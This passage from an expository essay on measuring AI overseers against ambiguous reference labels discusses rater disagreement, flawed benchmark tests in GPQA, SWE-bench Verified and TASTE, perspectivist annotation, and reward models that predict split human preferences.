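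Guerdan and colleagues suggest ranking items by how well raters agree and putting those below some threshold on the list of suspect items. This takes little effort, but it would list most of the letter T's from the Tall T's Game, even though each can be settled with a ruler. It would also leave off an ambiguous item that all the raters happened to read the same way. Either kind of error would make the bounds worse, because they depend on the list.

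### Why a human ceiling is not a limit

Evaluators often compare an overseer with a *human ceiling*, the rate at which other experts match the reference answers. Despite its name, an overseer can exceed this rate. If two experts read the instructions the same way and each errs independently on 10% of items, they agree on 82%, while a judge who never erred would match either expert on 90%.

Rao and Callison-Burch give an example from a dataset of answers to everyday questions. Individual raters matched the rounded average of the other raters 55.4% of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the average of all the raters 68.1% of the time. The two targets differ slightly, but the rule's higher score doesn't show that it judges answers better than people do.

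For the same reason, it proves little that a model grader matches the rate at which humans agree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas report that a model grader on HealthBench agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, but the grader's disagreements with physicians may have had quite different causes from the physicians' disagreements among themselves.

### GPQA: experts who went back over their mistakes

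GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists so that people could not find the answers by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field chose the reference answer 65% of the time. Skilled non-experts chose it 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they had full access to the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

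The experts' accuracy rises nine points, to 74%, after an adjustment that sources describe in two ways. Rein and colleagues, who built GPQA, say that it leaves out clear mistakes that the experts identified in retrospect. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* says that it leaves out questions that the experts identified as flawed. The nine points are errors by the experts under the first description, but faults in the reference set under the second. The first description is safer because Rein and colleagues know the adjustment first-hand.

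On that account, 74% is roughly how often an expert who avoids recognisable mistakes agrees with the question's author. The other 26% can include mistakes the experts never recognised, errors in the answer key, and questions with more than one defensible answer. The 74% figure does not measure how many questions have a sound answer, and a more capable expert or a model can score well above it.

GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers usually report, contains the 198 questions that both expert validators got right and most non-experts got wrong. This selection removes most wrong answer keys. If 10% of the keys were wrong, and each expert independently matched a correct key 75% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, only about 0.2% of the questions that passed both experts would have a wrong key. But the selection also makes the validators' score on Diamond 100% by construction, and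 fresh experts would do worse.

### SWE-bench: tests that enforce one reading

SWE-bench measures how well a model fixes real problems in open-source software. The model sees a description of the problem, and its solution is graded by hidden tests written for the original fix. These tests serve as the reference answer, but they can reject a solution that meets every requirement in the description.

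For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 38.3% for descriptions that were too vague and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. One task's description reported only that the software ignored a setting called "copy", but the hidden test required a warning with particular wording, which the original programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

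Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI used the harshest rating. This catches more faults but exaggerates how common they are. If each developer wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, 27% of sound tasks would get at least one flag. OpenAI accepted this exaggeration because it wanted a clean set. It removed 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score with the best available setup rose from 16% to 33.2%. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that unfair tests had made the earlier scores understate the model's ability.

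The cleaning was incomplete. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation that the description does not require | 35.5% |
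| Tests check for functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One test imports a function named "get_annotation", so a working solution fails if its function has a different name. Another test checks fixes for three separate problems, but the description mentions only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 found hard, because the engineers looked only at those. Even so, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, have serious faults. If no solver could pass those without inside knowledge, a flawless programmer would score at most 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%. This ceiling comes from the tests and does not measure how well people program. OpenAI did not measure a human score, though in 2024 it expected a typical engineer to fall short of 100%.

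Models can also exceed such a ceiling because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning drew it from a later version of the software. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes. Having seen the answers helps a model match the reading that the tests enforce, so its agreement with the reference rises even if its programming does not improve. Correcting for $a$ would then add to the error, because it would credit the model with handling ambiguity that it never faced. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

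### TASTE: when the reference is one researcher's preference

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) has the least settled reference answers. It is a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research, and a model must pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models in the main comparison, was right on 60%, while human researchers would be right on an estimated 77%.

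Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Each reference answer comes from one researcher, who had to be strongly confident and have scored the two proposals at least two points apart. One researcher supplied about 40% of the answers. To get the 77%, Baig and colleagues compared these answers with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they used one person's score for the first and another's for the second.

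Reasonable changes to the method move the human figure a good deal:

| How the human figure was estimated | Human researchers |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, 85 pairs without ties | 77% |
| Different choices of which pairs to drop when a proposal appeared too often | 70% to 82% |
| Only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals | 83% |
| Only the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals | about 70% |

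On those last 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62%, so the gap between the model and the researchers fell from 17 points to about 8. With so few pairs, both estimates of the gap are imprecise.

The researchers' 77% agreement also does not establish how often they are right. If they all applied the criteria the same way and each erred independently on 13% of pairs, they would agree on 77%, and a flawless judge would match the reference answers on 87%. They would also agree on 77% if nobody erred but their readings conflicted on 23% of pairs. A flawless judge who shared the labeller's reading would then score 100%. Correcting Fable 5's 60% gives an accuracy under its own reading of 64% in the first case and 69% in the second. The model would therefore still not be a good judge after correcting for ambiguity on the scale seen among the researchers, though its reading may conflict with theirs more often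 than theirs conflict with one another.

The researchers' recorded discussions suggest that both ambiguous instructions and judging mistakes contributed to the disagreements. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main reason. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone did not know of earlier work. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, which the instructions left partly open. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise. Those are beliefs about the world that future research may settle, so they don't fit well under either ambiguous instructions or judging mistakes.

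Some of the models' failures are easier to classify. The instructions told judges to ignore how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, so failures caused by using that criterion were judging errors under any permissible reading. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations were based on that criterion. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five models by 17 points on the 18 pairs of this kind.

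Splitting the pairs by agreement is less informative because one group is small. Fable 5 matched the reference on 64% of the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' comparisons supported the reference, and on 56% of the 16 pairs where most contradicted it. The confidence interval for the 56% runs from about 33% to 77%.

The main test asked models to predict a particular researcher's preference, so Fable 5's 60% measures its accuracy under someone else's reading. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own preferences, Fable 5 again scored 60%, but Claude Opus 5 went from 51% to 62%. The reference answers were still the researchers' preferences, so this version doesn't measure accuracy under the model's own reading either.

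A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. A researcher with a day to read the earlier work might correctly disagree with the reference answer, and the benchmark would count that as a mistake.

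## One correct answer or several: what to do with the disagreement that remains

When a reference answer is one researcher's preference, as in *TASTE*, a mismatch may only mean that two people want different things. Some of these disagreements usually remain after an evaluator has found the errors and clarified the instructions. Researchers disagree about whether such items have a correct answer, and therefore about how to handle the ratings.

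### One truth, many perspectives, or a choice by purpose

The traditional view is that every item has one correct label, which imperfect judges can find together by a majority, an average or a weighted vote. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) still takes this view, estimating a single "ground-truth" label for each pair of AI responses and a reliability score for each rater. Assuming one correct label makes sense for tasks like the Tall T's Game, where each letter is either taller than it is wide or not.

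Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject the assumption that there is one correct answer for tasks that involve interpreting meaning. They asked people how two medical terms in a sentence were related. One sentence said that during the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't say so, and people disagreed about it. They agreed on a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement is useful because it can show which sentences are unclear.

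They also oppose detailed guidelines, which they say raise agreement by making people choose labels they don't believe are correct. Under one set of guidelines, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the nation's capital counted as saying that she was located there.

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, develop this into a research programme called *perspectivism*. In the weak version, researchers collect many opinions but may still combine them into one label. In the strong version, they keep all the labels for training and evaluation. One argument for keeping them is that the majority verdict may represent hardly anyone. When 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. But radiologists who each misdiagnosed about one image in nine would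 produce much the same result, so the figure doesn't show that the minority diagnoses were legitimate.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that the right approach depends on what the labels are for. *Prescriptive* annotation asks judges to apply one belief, which the guidelines spell out. It suits a company that wants a model to enforce its content policy. *Descriptive* annotation asks judges for their own opinions, and suits a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful. If judges disagree under prescriptive instructions, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. Under descriptive instructions, the disagreement may be what the researcher wants to measure.

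To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
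| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking about criteria made a difference only when people also had detailed guidelines. The groups without them tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that people who got only a short definition fell back on their own opinions. The researchers measured agreement rather than accuracy, so the experiment does not show that the guidelines reduced mistakes. No group received an equally long text that did not clarify the definition, so some of the gain in agreement could come from more careful reading.

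People can judge the same facts differently depending on the question they are asked. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people were less likely to say that something broke a rule than to say it had the features the rule prohibited. An evaluator who wants to enforce a rule therefore can't simply ask for descriptions and convert the answers into verdicts.

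### Disagreement among screened raters

If disagreement came only from random carelessness, it should average out as researchers screen the raters and collect more labels. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested this on 500 sentence pairs. For each pair, 50 online workers used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. The researchers removed workers whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's or who had given too few usable ratings. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

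Pavlick and Kwiatkowski assumed that careless errors would scatter the ratings around a single peak at the true answer. For each pair of sentences, they fitted one curve with a single peak and another that could have several, then tested both on ten ratings they had held back. One peak was enough for most pairs, but 20% had a second peak that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Where the flexible curve had more than one peak, it usually predicted the held-back ratings better than the single-peaked curve did. In one of these pairs, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

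Giving people more context did not reduce the disagreement. In an exploratory follow-up, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared two words, 0.41 when they saw the words in sentences and 0.56 when they also saw a whole paragraph. Longer texts take more effort to read, so some of the increase may come from inattention. But the flexible curve's advantage also nearly doubled between words and sentences, and random inattention should not create separate peaks.

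Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, a dataset they call ChaosNLI. Workers first had to get five easy items right, and about 40% failed this test for the sentence-pair tasks. In the main task, about one item in ten was a control with a nearly unanimous answer, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the controls fell below 75%.

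Some items still divided people evenly. One sentence described a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise. Half the workers said it followed that the person was "falling to safety", and the other half said the sentence left this open.

Other disputes disappeared with more labels. Three of the five original labellers had said that a woman wearing headphones was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new workers said that the sentence didn't establish this. The majority label changed for 25% of the items from one source and 32% from another. Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the five original labellers agreed, so changes would be much rarer in an ordinary sample. The changed items make up about 4% and 5% of the full sets they came from.

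Independent mistakes can't explain a split like the one over the parachute sentence. The screened workers got about 92% of the control items right. If they had made independent mistakes at the same rate on the parachute sentence, about 8 of the 100 would have answered wrong, and 50 wrong answers would be practically impossible.

Shared mistakes are much harder to rule out. A misleading sentence may fool half of its readers, and another hundred readers would then divide in the same way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's test has the same weakness, because a common misreading can create a second peak that also appears in the held-back ratings. Aroyo and Welty found medical experts making such a mistake. A sentence mentioned that haemophilia and the joint disease it causes were related, without saying how. The experts labelled the sentence as stating the cause because they already knew that haemophilia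 causes the disease. More experts would probably have given the same label.

ChaosNLI also required workers to choose a single category, and its instructions were to pick the best one when uncertain. An even split could therefore come from a hundred people who all found both answers reasonable.

### What reward models learn from split votes

The treatment of split votes affects how AI models behave after training. Developers usually combine several people's rankings, for example by majority rule, before they train a reward model on them, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes. A common kind of reward model, called Bradley–Terry, gives each response a single reward $r$ and calculates the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as

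$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose three of five raters prefer A. If the developer keeps only the majority label, training treats A as the certain winner and keeps pushing the two rewards apart. With all five labels, the best fit is a 60% probability that a rater prefers A, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.41 between the rewards.

Zhang and colleagues, who also classified the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, tried both methods on those datasets. Training on individual labels made the reward model less confident, even where raters agreed. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed on a winner, the average probability it assigned to the higher-scoring response fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

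Zhang and colleagues then measured how well reward models could recognise pairs on which raters had strong, opposite preferences. They used AUROC, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen pair of this kind as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Reward model | Preferences predicted correctly (MultiPref, HelpSteer2) | Recognising split pairs, AUROC (MultiPref, HelpSteer2) |
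|---|---|---|
| Single reward, majority labels | 66.3%, 68.3% | 0.458, 0.482 |
| Single reward, individual labels | 64.8%, 67.8% | 0.438, 0.489 |
| Mean and spread of the reward | 66.4%, 68.4% | 0.615, 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores from 1 to 5 | Not tested, 65.9% | Not tested, 0.648 |

The models with a single reward did slightly worse than guessing at recognising split pairs. One reason is that a small gap between two rewards can mean either that everyone considers the responses equal or that people strongly disagree about them. The model in the third row avoids this by predicting a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. The difference between two rewards then follows a normal distribution:

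$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

Here $\rho$ allows for raters judging similar responses similarly. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more counts as a strong preference. If the two means are equal and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of raters will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, it predicts that only 20% will call it a tie and that 23% will strongly prefer each response.

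This is a real improvement, but an AUROC of about 0.6 means the model still often ranks an agreed pair as more divisive than a split one. The predicted spread also doesn't show why raters disagree. If half the raters miss a false claim, the model learns to predict disagreement about a response that is wrong.

*RE-PO* (2025), a later method, still treats one answer as correct, but it uses individual labels to estimate how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 raters is and gives some of them less weight. Compared with standard training, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a model judge, from 36.7% to 41.1%, and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. As with Dawid and Skene's method, a low weight does not show that a rater was careless.

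HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* uses each rating's position in the list as a substitute for the rater's identity. The paper acknowledges that this may make the reliability estimates noisier.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead continues work on predicting a mean and a spread, using the share of raters who preferred each response. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item to study how to align language models when labels are ambiguous. Training on the full split of votes avoids false confidence, but vote shares don't show why people disagreed, so any shared mistakes remain in the data.

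*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether raters' answers reflect stable preferences. It argues that this varies with the task, the content and the rater, and that developers lack the tools to check. Where answers are unstable, keeping every label means keeping some that the raters would not give again.

### The consequences for overseeing AI

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend scoring models on how well they predict the whole distribution of human judgments. That is sensible for studying how people understand sentences, but it can penalise a good overseer. Suppose a policy report contains a false figure, which 70 of 100 experts notice and 30 miss. If an overseer gives "fail" a probability of $p$, the overseer's cross-entropy, a standard measure on which lower is better, is

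$$-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$$

An overseer who finds the false figure and is 99% sure the report should fail scores 1.39, while one who reproduces the experts' 70–30 split scores 0.61. The less capable overseer gets the better (lower) score because the target includes the experts' mistakes.

In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, Valette (2024) objects that perspectivism confuses sincerity with truth. A rater may sincerely mean a label and still be wrong about the text, and the label may also reflect tiredness from repetitive, badly paid work. Valette accepts that perspectivists don't claim to offer alternative scientific truths. Perspectivists also don't claim that every label is valid. Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that some differences come from inattention or negligence, and they list separating error from subjectivity as an open problem. Plank's slides for the 2024 NLPerspectives workshop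 on perspectivism still list it as open.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest some partial solutions: control items, checks on whether raters agree with themselves, and explicit limits on acceptable disagreement. For example, people might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Aroyo and Welty screen out workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with any other worker. This catches people who click at random, but it could also exclude the only judge who knows what ministry specialists need and keep two judges who share a misconception. Perspectivists can therefore answer the objection about careless errors well, but their answer about shared errors is much weaker.

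A single reference answer makes a test clearer, because an overseer either catches the false figure or doesn't. Its main drawback is that it can hide who chose the reading. Fleisig and colleagues point out that the online workers who often supply labels don't represent the wider population, and that someone from an affected community may give labels far from the average because they know more. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes a similar point about training, that the method of combining labels determines which interpretations a model can still learn from. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) call treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

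Defenders of a single answer can reply that somebody has to choose a reading whenever a system must act in one way. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines make the choice visible, so people can challenge it. This is a good defence of a stated rule, but not of a majority vote based on a reading nobody wrote down. But guidelines give a lot of power to whoever writes them, and Röttger and colleagues accept that no guidelines cover every case.

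Fleisig and colleagues say that many tasks need both prescriptive and descriptive instructions. Choosing between the two is harder for these tasks. A rubric for policy reports, for example, might cover both whether the figures are correct and whether the writing is engaging. An evaluator can choose separately for each criterion, setting a fixed rule for the figures and accepting a range of opinions on the writing.

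### Deciding what to do with each item

An evaluator should deal with errors before deciding how many correct answers an item has. In the earlier example of 30 disputed policy reports, the reference answer for the 20 with a false figure is "fail", however many judges passed them. That leaves the ten disputes that are only about the audience. For each of these, the evaluator can ask the following questions in order and stop at the first yes:

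| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does someone have the authority to say which reading applies? | Settle the item under that reading |
| Do several readings matter, and can the evaluator state each one? | Split the item into a separate version for each reading |
| Is the range of opinion itself worth knowing? | Keep the distribution of verdicts |

If every answer is no, the evaluator should drop the item from the accuracy score and report having done so.

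Who has the authority to decide depends on the question. The person who commissioned a report can say who will read it, and a platform can say what its own policy means. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "expert-driven" to "democratic" decisions, with medical questions near the expert end and a community's own norms near the democratic end. A majority of judges has no special authority over what the report's author wanted. Whoever decides should do so before seeing the verdicts, and the evaluator should record the decision and who made it.

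If the reports are for both legislators and ministry specialists, the ten disputed reports become 20 items, each with a stated audience and its own reference answer. The overseer has to know which audience applies to each item. The two items from the same report are not independent, so the evaluator should not count them as separate reports when calculating confidence intervals.

Keeping the distribution makes sense when the evaluator wants to know how readers will respond, but it takes many judges. If 9 of 15 judges fail a report, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such judges who would fail it runs from about 36% to 80%. If 60 of 100 fail it, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%. Aroyo and Welty found that 15 to 20 workers per sentence were enough for a stable pattern of labels, but the results they show combine 30 sentences, so a single item may need more. The judges should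 also come from the population whose opinions matter and have passed checks for careless errors.

Dropping items that divide people can be the fairest choice when keeping them would penalize a reasonable policy. Zhang and colleagues found that a model judge picked a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref pairs that divided people, about as often as on pairs where people agreed (73.1%). They also examined the 50 prompts they ranked most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, some AI models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred compliance. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an underspecified request, and its response lost in five of the six. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating general ability only on items where people largely agree.

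Plank warns that filtering out disputed items wastes data, and that training only on items with high agreement can make a model worse. Filtering is even riskier when an evaluator is measuring an overseer. Suppose the overseer missed the false figure in 12 of the 20 faulty reports, the expert missed it in the other 8, and both were right about the 70 reports on which they agreed. If the evaluator drops only the ten disputes about audience, the overseer is right on 78 of 90 reports, or 87%. If the evaluator drops all 30 disputed reports, the overseer scores 100% on the 70 that remain.
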